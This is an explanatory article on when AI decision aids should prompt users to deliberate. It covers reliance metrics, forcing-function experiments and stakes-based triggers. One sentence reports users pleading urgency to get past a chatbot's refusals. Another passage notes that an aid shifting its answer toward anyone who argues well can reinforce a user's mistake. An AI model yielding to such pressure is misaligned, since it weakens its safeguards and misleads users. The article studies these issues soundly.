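# When should an AI decision aid make its user stop and think? Triggering deliberation prompts by stakes and user trust

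## The problem: people accept wrong advice, and constant interruption has a price

An AI decision aid is software that makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to the user. Doctors use such aids in cancer screening, and banks use them for loan decisions. The advice is often right but sometimes wrong, so the user has to decide each time whether to follow it. Some designers add a step that makes the user stop and think before accepting the advice. These steps take time and annoy people, so designers also have to decide when to show them.

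Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever, a headache and aching muscles, and correctly thinks it is influenza. She then opens an AI decision aid, which shows dengue fever with a confidence of 85%. If she changes her diagnosis to dengue, she ends up worse off than if she had never opened the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) describes how such an error could arise. A screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, when dengue was more common than influenza or colds, may find dengue too often later on. The doctor's screen doesn't show where the training data came from. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl et al., 2023) gives a similar example with higher stakes, in which a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided misses it because of incorrect AI advice.

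### Four ways a disagreement can end

The doctor first forms her own judgment, then sees the advice, and then makes a final decision, which may differ from her first. Psychologists who study how people take advice from each other call this the judge-advisor system (the "judge" is whoever has to decide), and Schemmer and colleagues adapted it to AI. When the doctor's first answer and the advice differ, and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes: she takes right advice, rejects right advice, takes wrong advice, or rejects wrong advice.

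Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. (The vocabulary varies a good deal. Schemmer and colleagues also call under-reliance "incorrect self-reliance", and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has "corrective overriding" for the rejection of wrong advice.)

In an invented example, a doctor and an AI aid disagree in 100 cases. The aid is right in 60, and the doctor's first answer is right in the other 40.

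| | She takes the advice | She keeps her own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 36 | 24 (under-reliance) | 60 |
| Advice is wrong | 10 (over-reliance) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The doctor accepted the aid's advice in 10 of the 40 cases where it was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 25%. She rejected it in 24 of the 60 cases where it was right, an under-reliance rate of 40%. Dividing both counts by all 100 cases would mix up her behaviour with the quality of the aid. Her final answer was right in 66 cases and wrong in 34. That is better than the 40 she would have got right alone or the 60 she would have got right by always following the aid.

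A designer who looks only at over-reliance can do harm. Suppose a warning makes this doctor less willing to take advice, whether right or wrong. She now keeps her own answer in five of the ten cases where she used to take wrong advice, but also in nine of the 36 where she used to take right advice. Over-reliance falls from 25% to 12.5%, but under-reliance rises from 40% to 55%, and right decisions fall from 66 to 62. Whether the warning is still worthwhile depends on the stakes, meaning how much is lost if the decision is wrong, who bears the loss, and how reversible it is. In this example, the warning is worthwhile only if taking wrong advice does, on average, more than 1.8 times (nine divided by five) as much damage as rejecting right advice.

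The table also classifies the doctor's reliance with hindsight, which Fok and Weld (2023) object to in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer, with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is plainly sensible, but if this happens to be the one case where it errs, the table still records over-reliance. They call this scoring "outcome-graded" and prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which reliance is appropriate when one could expect the AI to do better than the person. The objection matters to prompt designers because nobody knows which row of the table a case belongs to when a prompt would have to appear. Designers can score the system by outcomes afterwards, but they have to base the decision to interrupt on what they can expect at the time.

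### What agreement leaves out

A hospital might measure how much its doctors rely on the aid by counting how often the final diagnosis matches the advice. This count is easy to make but shows very little about reliance, because it includes cases where the doctor reached the same answer on her own. Suppose the 100 disagreements came from a month with 300 cases, and in the other 200 the doctor had reached the aid's answer before she saw it. Both were right in 180 of those cases and wrong in 20. If she kept her answer in all 200, her final diagnosis matches the advice in 246 of the 300 cases, or 82%, although she reached 200 of those 246 diagnoses on her own.

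For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) separates the agreement fraction, which is how often the user's decision matches the advice, from the switch fraction, which is how often the user adopts the advice after first disagreeing with it. The doctor's switch fraction is 46%. Even the switch fraction doesn't show whether she was right to switch, which is why we need the two rows of the table.

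Some researchers also count cases in which the user already agreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this "traditional" count alongside the one that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. On the traditional count, a user who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if it was her own answer all along. The doctor's over-reliance then becomes 30 out of 60, or 50%, and her under-reliance 24 out of 240, or 10%. She looks too credulous on these figures, whereas the 25% over-reliance and 40% under-reliance calculated without the agreements made her look too sceptical, though both pairs describe the same month's work. A published over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases it includes.

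When a task has more than two possible answers, the doctor and the aid can disagree and both be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, count every switch to a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues count a switch only if the user's first answer was right. The stricter count seems better at isolating the harm from the advice, because a doctor who moves from one wrong diagnosis to another would have been wrong anyway.

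All of this assumes a definite moment of decision and a right or wrong answer, and conversations with chatbots often have neither. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a user may exchange many messages with a language model, accept one claim in a reply and reject the next, and adopt the model's framing of the problem without ever accepting a recommendation. The four outcomes fit a doctor choosing between influenza and dengue much better than they fit someone asking a chatbot whether to change careers.

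### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The standard definition of trust in this literature, from the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, is the user's belief that the AI will help in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the observable act of following the advice. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who does not trust a bank adviser but decides, on reflection, that the adviser's recommendation is still the best option. A person may also trust an adviser in general but conclude that a particular piece of advice is mistaken.

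Fatigue and haste can also lead people to accept advice they don't fully trust. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on AI partly to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor at the end of a long shift may accept a diagnosis of dengue despite misgivings about the aid, because checking would take ten minutes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

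This need not be irrational. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the case oneself. Let P_AI be the chance that the aid is right, P_H the chance that the doctor would be right if she worked the case through, λ the cost of that effort, and S the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. She does better, by her own lights, to accept whenever

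P_AI > P_H − λ/S.

Suppose she would be right 80% of the time on her own and the aid 75%. If the effort counts as 1 unit and S is 10, the threshold is 70%, so she accepts advice from an aid that is less accurate than she is. If S is 100, the threshold is 79%, and she works the case through. Higher stakes bring the threshold closer to her own accuracy, but the two are equal only when working the case through takes no effort. The model assumes that she knows both probabilities, which no real doctor does, so it can't be used to estimate how often over-reliance has this cause. It does show that a user can over-rely on an aid even when her opinion of it is accurate, in which case trying to correct that opinion would not help.

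Measures of trust and reliance therefore provide different evidence. If the doctor rates her trust in the aid at eight out of ten, that is evidence about whether she will accept its next diagnosis, but she may still reject it. If she accepts ten diagnoses in a row, she may trust the aid, be tired, or have agreed with each diagnosis.

### What it costs to interrupt

Friction is anything deliberately added to an interface that makes using AI output take more time, effort or attention, such as an extra click or a disclaimer. A deliberation prompt is a form of friction meant to make the user think before accepting or rejecting AI advice. For example, the interface might ask the doctor to enter her own diagnosis before it displays the aid's, or show her the best argument against dengue. A prompt is a gate if she must complete it or wait it out before she can go on. An "accept" button that stays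 inactive for ten seconds is a gate, but a counter-argument in a side panel is not, because she can ignore it. Researchers use "cognitive forcing function" for any design that interrupts quick acceptance and forces analysis.

Such designs can reduce over-reliance, but Fok and Weld note that they usually slow decisions, demand more effort and leave users less satisfied. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) observe that a fixed delay also burdens users who have already thought about the task, while those who have not can wait it out without thinking. Their writing tool instead locks the chatbot's direct text generation until the writer's draft contains a position and at least one argument for it.

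Uniform prompting shows the same prompt on every decision. For the doctor with 300 cases a month, a 30-second prompt adds up to 150 minutes. She changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in ten of those cases, so even if the prompts prevented all ten errors, they would take 15 minutes of her time for each one. If they prevented half, they would take 30 minutes for each.

Adaptive prompting shows the prompt only when a trigger rule returns "prompt". The trigger rule is a function of signals about the decision, the AI and the user. A simple rule would be to prompt the doctor whenever she is about to abandon her own answer for the aid's. This happens 46 times a month, so the prompts would take 23 minutes, and they would cover all ten of the errors. But in 36 of those 46 cases she would be right to switch, and some of the prompts might lead her to keep her own answer instead. The rule also never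 prompts her in the 20 cases where she and the aid make the same mistake, which a uniform prompt would give her a chance to catch.

The rule also adds work for the doctor, because the software has to collect her first diagnosis to know that she is changing it. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice is itself a deliberation prompt. The same complication affects the research. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided first and saw the advice afterwards, so members of the comparison group in such a study have already had to think, even if they get no extra prompt.

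### The parts of an adaptive system

To do better than the simple rule, a designer needs some way of telling the ten bad switches from the 36 good ones before the outcome is known. The stakes of the case may help, and so may signs that the user accepts advice too readily. An adaptive system puts such information to work in a fixed order:

1. The system gathers signals. For the fever patient these might be the harm a wrong diagnosis would do, the aid's confidence of 85%, and the doctor's recent record of accepting advice.
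2. The trigger rule turns the signals into a decision to prompt or to stay out of the way. Some systems choose among several forms of assistance instead of a plain yes or no, and researchers call such a rule, which is usually learned from data, a policy.
3. If the rule fires, the doctor meets the prompt. She may reconsider, or click through it.
4. She enters a final diagnosis. In time it may turn out to be right or wrong.
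5. The system updates its signals with what she did and, where it can, with how the case ended. The next patient starts from there.

The last step is harder in a clinic than in a laboratory. Srinivasan and Thomason tell participants the correct answer after every problem and then ask them to rate their trust from 0 to 10, and they state that their setup assumes both the user and the AI can observe the truth. A doctor who rejects the aid's advice and sends a patient home with a diagnosis of influenza may never hear whether she was right. The system would then have a record of her decision but not of the outcome, so a rule that learns from her record would learn mostly from what she did and only occasionally from whether it was correct.

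The prompts also change the record that the system draws its signals from. If the doctor keeps her own diagnosis after reading an argument against dengue, the system cannot tell whether she would have kept it without the argument. Her acceptance rate may fall because she has become more careful, or because accepting now takes 30 seconds longer than refusing.

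## What each kind of prompt does, and what it costs

Cognitive forcing functions came to AI from medicine, where a checklist, a diagnostic time-out or an instruction to rule out an alternative interrupts a doctor who may have settled on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted them to AI advice because explanations had not helped users notice badly reasoned recommendations as well as designers had expected. In several studies users followed wrong advice despite the explanations, which in some cases may have made this worse. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and don't work through what it contains. In their account, a forcing function is supposed to make users switch at the moment of decision from what psychologists call System 1 thinking, which is fast and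 automatic, to System 2 thinking, which is slow and takes effort.

### Changing when the advice appears

The simplest prompt is a forced wait. The doctor opens the aid, and for 30 seconds it shows her nothing. The wait is meant to let her form her own hypothesis, then check the aid's explanation against it. Thinking takes no extra time, since she loses the 30 seconds either way, but she can spend them reading her messages instead. A long wait may also seem out of proportion to the task. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, considered long delays for a chatbot and dropped them, partly because the delays might feel like a punishment.

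A second design makes the doctor answer before she sees the advice. The aid displays "dengue" only after she has entered "influenza". This gets her to gather the evidence for her own view before the aid's answer can bias her towards it (psychologists call this bias anchoring). If the two answers differ, she may also be curious about why. The design fails if she types the first thing that comes to mind to get to the advice. It may also fail if she defends "influenza" because she has already committed to it. And she has to make a full unaided decision every time, which is often the work the aid was meant to save.

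Giving advice only on request asks less of the doctor. The aid hides its suggestion until she clicks a button, so she has to decide whether she wants help. People sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them, and Buçinca and colleagues expected users to be more willing to engage with an explanation they had asked for. But if the doctor clicks every time out of habit, the prompt only adds a click to an ordinary aid. If she never clicks, she misses advice that would have corrected her.

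### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested these three designs on 199 online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten ingredients. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little.

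Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. In the three forcing designs, participants either waited 30 seconds for the advice, with a message that the AI was processing the image, gave their own answer before seeing the advice, or had a button that revealed it. Each participant used two designs, with twelve scored meals in each. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong, even if the participant would have chosen it unaided.

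| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Full decision right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Full decision right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion in full | – | 30% | 26% |

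When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced over-reliance on its choice of ingredient by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. Over-reliance on the full decision, which also included the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not statistically significant. With forcing, participants found the right ingredient in 27% of the meals where the AI was wrong, while people who had no AI found it in 49% of the same meals. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

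The forcing designs did not improve accuracy across all the meals. In the table's averages, participants given plain explanations found the right ingredient in 56% of all meals but in only 8% of the quarter where the AI was wrong, so they must have found it in about 72% of the others. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives about 67%. Forcing seems to have made people reject some right advice along with the wrong advice, and there was three times as much right advice as wrong. An experiment of this size can't establish a five-point difference, but the estimate is consistent with the lack of overall improvement.

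The experiment also can't tell a designer which of the three prompts to use, since Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is a correlation, in which participants did best on the misleading meals under the designs they trusted and liked least. The average ratings show a weaker pattern. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They trusted the forcing designs a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were a little less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task about equally difficult either way.

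### People who enjoy thinking

Participants also answered four questions about their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split the sample at the median. Forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions on misleading meals from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the change was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think, and they worried that it would widen the gap between the two groups.

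The gap is much smaller for the choice of ingredient, where the upper half improved from 8% to 29% and the lower half from 9% to 26%. Both gains were significant. Over-reliance in that choice fell from 77% to 57% in the upper half and from 50% to 37% in the lower half, but only the upper half's drop was significant. The researchers tested each half separately, so the evidence that the upper half benefited more is weaker than a direct comparison of the two effects would provide.

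The people who gained most from forcing, those in the upper half for need for cognition, trusted the forcing designs less than plain explanations and were less keen to use them. Ratings from the lower half hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might therefore accept stricter prompts, and might need them.

An experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence makes that suggestion look less promising. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among 373 participants. The designs failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The summary in *AI Watchdog* doesn't describe the designs or give effect sizes, so the reason they failed is unclear from it. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about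 applying a result based on photographs of meals to clinical decisions.

### Asking a question about the advice

A designer can also show the advice right away and ask the user a short question about it. The aid might ask the doctor what the diagnosis of dengue assumes. This should make her examine a premise she would otherwise overlook, such as that dengue is common where her patient lives.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on 214 people who were reviewing AI-written work. For each of five writing tasks, participants received the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans and carried it over into the drafts. One group had to pick at least one step of the plan and identify an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. Another group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen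 if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues counted participants as over-relying if they accepted work that contained an error when they wrote their feedback.

The group that looked for assumptions over-relied least and the what-if group most, and this was the only significant difference in over-reliance between any two groups. Neither question differed significantly from the "Proceed" button, though over-reliance was numerically higher in the what-if group than in the control group. The paper's abstract states that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this is based on a comparison with the what-if question. A designer deciding whether to prompt at all needs the comparison with no prompt.

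The paper's two analyses of accuracy also contradict each other. In the simple comparison, the assumptions group judged the work most accurately, followed by the group with both exercises, the control group and the what-if group. The second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, gives the reverse order, with the assumptions group's odds of an accurate judgment at 0.45 times the control group's. Participants were also less accurate on tasks with planted errors in the first analysis, but more accurate on them in the second. Coding accurate answers as inaccurate in the second analysis would explain both reversals, but that is a guess. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is poor evidence that either question helps.

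The study by Ghosh and colleagues is more informative about how questions fail. They designed the assumptions question to make people analyse an argument and the what-if question to make them test a hypothesis. Participants' descriptions of how the exercises affected their thinking tended to show the reverse, although the difference was not significant. In interviews with 12 other people, several described the what-if question as a way to double-check the plan, and few traced what would follow from a change. The questions also had no wrong answers, so a participant could click any option and move on.

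Overall workload didn't differ significantly among the four groups. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the combination, which was the longest prompt. But over-reliance was no lower with both exercises than with the assumptions question by itself.

Requiring a written answer may add little to a plain warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built software that watches a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user when it detects manipulation, such as flattery or the promotion of a brand. They tested it on 150 people in five groups. Without any warning, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that the chatbot was steering them towards. A warning at the moment of detection reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%,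 which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The study therefore can't show that writing made the warning worse, but it gives no sign that the extra work helped. (These warnings appeared only on detection, and following a manipulative recommendation is not quite the same as following a wrong one.)

### Arguing against the advice

A counter-argument prompt shows the user a case against the AI's recommendation, or asks her to make one. The doctor might read that her patient hasn't travelled and that influenza would explain every symptom. She then has to weigh a specific alternative. This resembles the old medical practice of ruling out another diagnosis more than waiting or pressing a button does.

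If the patient does have dengue, a counter-argument gives the doctor a well-made case for the wrong diagnosis, and she may believe it. She may also stop reading the objections once she learns that the software produces one for every diagnosis. A designer could generate counter-arguments only when the aid is probably wrong, but that requires a trigger rule, so the prompt would no longer be uniform.

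None of the three forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues reported from the 2021 experiment asked users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The experiment is still sometimes taken as evidence for this form. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, describe it as having shown that over-reliance falls when users must consider this.

A structured discussion with the AI goes further because the user can respond. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built one for predicting whether a university would admit a graduate applicant. The user first states how much each part of the application, such as the grades or the recommendation letters, raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The AI then displays its own figures beside the user's. The user can discuss any of them in a chat, where a language model supplies statistics from the prediction model and questions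 the user's reasons. The aim is to break a general disagreement into specific ones that the user can examine.

The AI's figures can change during the discussion as well. The system scores the strength of the user's argument, S, and has an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, U, which runs from 0 to 1. The new figure for the disputed item is

[(1 − U) × AI's figure + S × user's figure] / (1 − U + S).

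If U is 0.2 and S is 0.8, the two weights are equal and the AI's figure moves halfway to the user's. The figure would move less if the AI were more certain or the argument weaker.

Ma and colleagues ran the experiment with 153 people who had been through graduate admission. One group used the discussion system, one decided alone, and one answered first, then saw the AI's prediction and an explanation before making a final decision. The third group is a demanding comparison because answering first is already a forcing function. Each participant judged four applicants, and the researchers had chosen difficult cases on which the AI was right only half the time.

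With the discussion, participants' final decisions were wrong in 47% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 65% in the answer-first group. Ma and colleagues use this measure for over-reliance, so it includes people who were already wrong before they saw the advice. When the AI was right, 32% of decisions were wrong with the discussion and 29% without it, not a significant difference. Overall accuracy was 59.8% with the discussion and 52.4% without it. Neither group differed significantly from the people who worked alone.

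The median decision took 236 seconds with the discussion and 33 seconds in the answer-first group. Dividing the extra time by the gain in accuracy gives roughly 45 minutes for each additional right decision. Participants also trusted the discussion system less (4.47 against 5.52 on a seven-point scale), though lower trust is arguably a success when the AI is wrong half the time. Most thought the discussion had helped them decide, and 15 of the 48 noticed that the AI was biased in favour of American applicants.

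Discussing a decision with an AI carries risks that a pause doesn't. Thirteen participants were unsure why or how the AI had changed its figures, and eleven thought it changed them too much. A system that shifts its answer towards the view of anyone who argues well could make a user more confident in a mistake, because she may take the shift as confirmation.

### Effort spent on the prompt itself

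Chen and Gero studied what people do when every exchange with a chatbot contains an obstacle. They asked 24 people to write short answers to essay questions with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI and with six altered chatbots. One altered chatbot required users to give a tentative answer first. Another replied only with Socratic questions. A third required requests of at least 20 words, a fourth limited its replies to one sentence, a fifth hid each reply after 15 seconds, and the sixth showed its reply only while the user held down four keys.

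All six altered chatbots increased participants' workload and the time they took, compared with the ordinary chatbot, but also made participants feel more strongly that the writing was their own. An answer took a little over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. On average, writing with any of the six took longer than writing without AI. An aid that is slower than working alone needs to produce better work, and this study can't show whether these did, because Chen and Gero did not measure whether participants accepted wrong advice.

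Their recall results do suggest that the kind of effort matters. Participants later recalled much more of what they had written with the Socratic chatbot than with the ordinary one. Writing a tentative answer first did not reliably improve recall. When the text kept disappearing, one participant was thinking about how to deal with losing information when he wanted to be developing his ideas.

Participants also worked around the obstacles. One added strings of single letters to an ordinary request to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. When the text was hard to keep on the screen, people asked for shorter answers. A designer who counts completed prompts would count all of this as engagement. The study covered only participants' first few minutes with each design, so it can't show how well the prompts would work after months of use, when repetition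 may weaken them further.

### Is interruption all it takes?

On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman said this kind of research disappointed her. Studies of false news, computer security and AI advice all seemed to find that people decide better if something makes them stop for a moment, and she wondered whether interrupting them was really all it took. She thought her reaction was partly unfair, since the problems are important and the work may be rigorous. Her more serious doubt was that people can be thoughtless for different reasons, and that finding a large effect from a small nudge tends to hide those differences. She also expected the harder problems to involve people who are already deliberating but start from mistaken beliefs.

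The doctor with the dengue diagnosis could be one of these people. Suppose she considers the aid's advice carefully but assumes that its training data came from patients like hers, when the data came from an outbreak. A 30-second wait gives her more time to reason from the false assumption. A question about the assumptions behind the diagnosis might help her, but only if she can find out where the data came from.

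A commenter on Hullman's post replied that interrupting yourself is harder than it sounds. People go whole days without doing it, he wrote, and he recalled driving to work for 45 minutes and realising in the car park that he had paid attention to nothing. If users don't stop on their own, a device that reliably stops them is worth having, and researchers should ask why they don't stop.

Researchers can use the effect of a plain interruption to estimate how much attention alone can achieve, then measure more elaborate designs against it. By this standard, the discussion system is still unproven. Ma and colleagues usefully compared it with an answer-first design, but their participants spent seven times as long on each decision when they used the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. A fourth group that had to study the application for four minutes without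 any discussion would have shown how much. The results of Ghosh and colleagues tentatively suggest that interruption is not all that matters. Both of their questions interrupted people, yet one group over-relied less than the other.

### What an adaptive rule has to beat

A 30-second prompt on each of the doctor's 300 monthly cases would take two and a half hours a month. If it prevented a quarter of her ten switches to wrong advice, the proportion in the 2021 experiment, it would save her two or three errors, or about one for each hour spent. That benefit would disappear if the prompt also made her reject two or three of the 36 pieces of right advice she now takes, a loss of about 7%, which is roughly what the figures from the 2021 experiment imply. Discussing every case for as long as in the discussions Ma and colleagues observed would add almost 17 hours to her month.

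How often the advice is wrong makes a great difference here. Let q be the chance that it is wrong, G the gain in accuracy from prompting when it is wrong, and L the loss when it is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and time costs nothing, a prompt improves decisions only when

q × G > (1 − q) × L.

In the 2021 experiment, G was 19 percentage points for the choice of ingredient and L was about 5, so q had to exceed 21% for the prompts to improve total accuracy. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that threshold, and total accuracy barely changed. In the admissions experiment, G was 18 points and L was 3, so the threshold was 14%. That AI was wrong half the time, and accuracy rose. These thresholds are rough, because neither experiment could measure such small losses reliably, and users might respond differently to an AI with a different error rate. But an aid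 that is right 95% of the time has an error rate of 5%, well below both thresholds. On these figures, prompting its users on every case would take up their time and make their decisions slightly worse.

An adaptive rule therefore has to do better than both always prompting and never prompting. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw plain explanations with no prompt were about as accurate overall as those given the forcing designs, and they did not have to wait. Buçinca and colleagues proposed using the most effective prompts only in the small fraction of cases where a model based on the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition predicts a substantial improvement. If it had some estimate of the harm, such a rule could prompt at a lower chance of error when accepting a wrong recommendation would do more harm than rejecting a right one.

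## Stakes as a trigger: estimating what a wrong decision would cost

A rule that interrupts the doctor more readily when a mistake would do more harm needs an estimate of that harm before anyone knows whether she is making a mistake. The estimate depends on how much someone would lose, who would bear the loss, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time they would have to do so. Two wrong suggestions can look much the same on her screen but differ greatly in the harm they could lead to. Suppose her feverish patient has influenza and she accepts the aid's suggestion of dengue. He may have an unnecessary blood test and a few worrying days, and she can correct the diagnosis when the result comes back. If he instead has bacterial meningitis, and she accepts a suggestion of influenza and sends him home, he could die overnight.

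### Equal expected losses, different treatment

The obvious single number for summarizing all this would be the expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. In an invented example, a clerk at a small firm uses an AI aid that marks invoices as safe to pay, and three of the invoices marked safe have the same expected loss.

| Payment | Amount | Chance of fraud | Share the firm can recover | Expected loss |
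|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bank transfer | £1,000 | 10% | None | £100 |
| Large bank transfer | £100,000 | 0.1% | None | £100 |
| Card payment | £10,000 | 10% | 90% | £100 |

A rule that used only the last column would treat the three payments alike. But a firm with £50,000 in the bank could easily survive a £1,000 fraud, while a £100,000 fraud would put it out of business. The owner would be sensible to want a second person's approval for the large transfer but not for the small one. A big bank could absorb either loss, so it has much less reason to treat the two transfers differently.

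The card payment calls for a later prompt. Its expected loss is £100 if somebody notices the fraud before the deadline for disputing the charge, and £1,000 if nobody does. A reminder next week to check the statement would protect the firm from most of that loss, whereas a reminder next week about either bank transfer would come too late.

The table also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, a user works through a case only if she thinks getting it right justifies the effort. When the loss would fall on a loan applicant or a patient, she may give it less weight than they would, and so accept advice more readily than they would want. This is a reason to prompt more often when other people bear the loss, though it doesn't always apply, since many doctors take more care over a patient's health than over their own.

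Stopping to think can also cause harm. If a patient is bleeding heavily, a forced 30-second pause may do more harm than the mistake it could prevent, even though the patient's life is at stake.

### Where the estimate comes from

The easiest method is for the designer to sort decisions into fixed categories in advance. For example, a hospital committee might label two drugs as dangerous together, and the software then applies that label to every patient who would receive both. Errors typically occur because a label that fits the average patient may not fit the one being treated. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that the companies that compile such lists rate generic situations because they lack clinical information about the individual.

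Experts also disagree about severity labels. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared drug databases on the same 130 prescriptions. One database listed 766 possible interactions and rated 343 of them major, while another listed 1,172 and rated 64 major. A hospital that prompted its doctors to stop and think at every interaction rated major would interrupt them about five times as often with the first database as with the second.

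A system can instead calculate the stakes from data about the case, such as a dose, a loan amount or a blood test. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes software that rechecked its rules whenever a patient's medicines or laboratory values changed. It interrupted the doctor only when the result was a reason to avoid or stop a medicine or to adjust a dose. Otherwise, it displayed its advice without a pop-up.

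Case data mislead when the number in the record is a poor measure of the loss. A £2,000 loan is small for a bank, but it may decide whether the applicant can repair the van he needs for work. The stakes can also depend on the alternatives to the chosen option. One of the experts consulted for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions* argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is then less reason to run the risk. An aid that looks only at the dose would miss this, because the dose field doesn't record what else the doctor could prescribe.

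The system could also ask the user. The doctor may know things that no database records, such as that her patient lives alone and is unlikely to come back if he gets worse. But if answering "high stakes" brings a 30-second wait, she has a reason to answer "low". And if she hasn't thought of meningitis, she will answer "low" in good faith when she most needs the prompt. Users can also exaggerate the stakes. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that some people who met a refusal from the chatbot Claude pleaded urgency or emotional stakes to get past it.

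### Reading the stakes from a conversation

The remaining method is to have a language model read the conversation and judge what is at stake. Shao and colleagues did this for research, not to trigger prompts, with 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude in April and May 2026. The researchers, at Stanford, wrote the instructions, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran them on its own data and returned only grouped results to protect users' privacy.

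The model assigned each conversation to one of four tiers based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, how many people it would affect, and how serious a mistake would be. If the conversation involved no task with clear stakes, the model labeled it "not applicable".

| Tier | Example | Share of conversations with a task | Users mainly reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
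| Operational | Internal documentation | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | A delicate email to a client | 44% | 60% |
| High-stakes | A regulatory filing | 12% | 52% |

About a third of conversations (34%) had no such task. A rule that prompted users only in the top tier would interrupt about 8% of conversations, while one that also covered the "consequential" tier would interrupt about 37%.

The tiers also reflect what the researchers chose to count. Legal and financial guidance ranked as the most critical kind of work, with about 24% of its conversations in the top tier. Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked near the bottom, below creative writing. This may be partly because the instructions give weight to audience size, and a person's own symptoms have no audience. The model must also choose "not applicable" for pure questions and answers that produce no document or other product,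 so a question about whether chest pain is dangerous could go unrated. A system that used these instructions to trigger prompts might interrupt a user writing a client email but not one asking about chest pain.

Nobody knows how often the labels are right. For each measure, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until they matched on all ten. Agreement on the conversations used to tune the instructions is weak evidence that the model will label new ones correctly. A later trial on 10,000 conversations tested whether the labels were spread across the categories, but such a spread is little evidence of accuracy.

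The model also had access to the whole conversation, whereas a system that triggers prompts has to estimate the stakes before the user acts, perhaps from her first message. Someone who asks for help rewording a paragraph may mention only at the end that it belongs to a contract she has to sign that afternoon.

### Do people slow down on their own?

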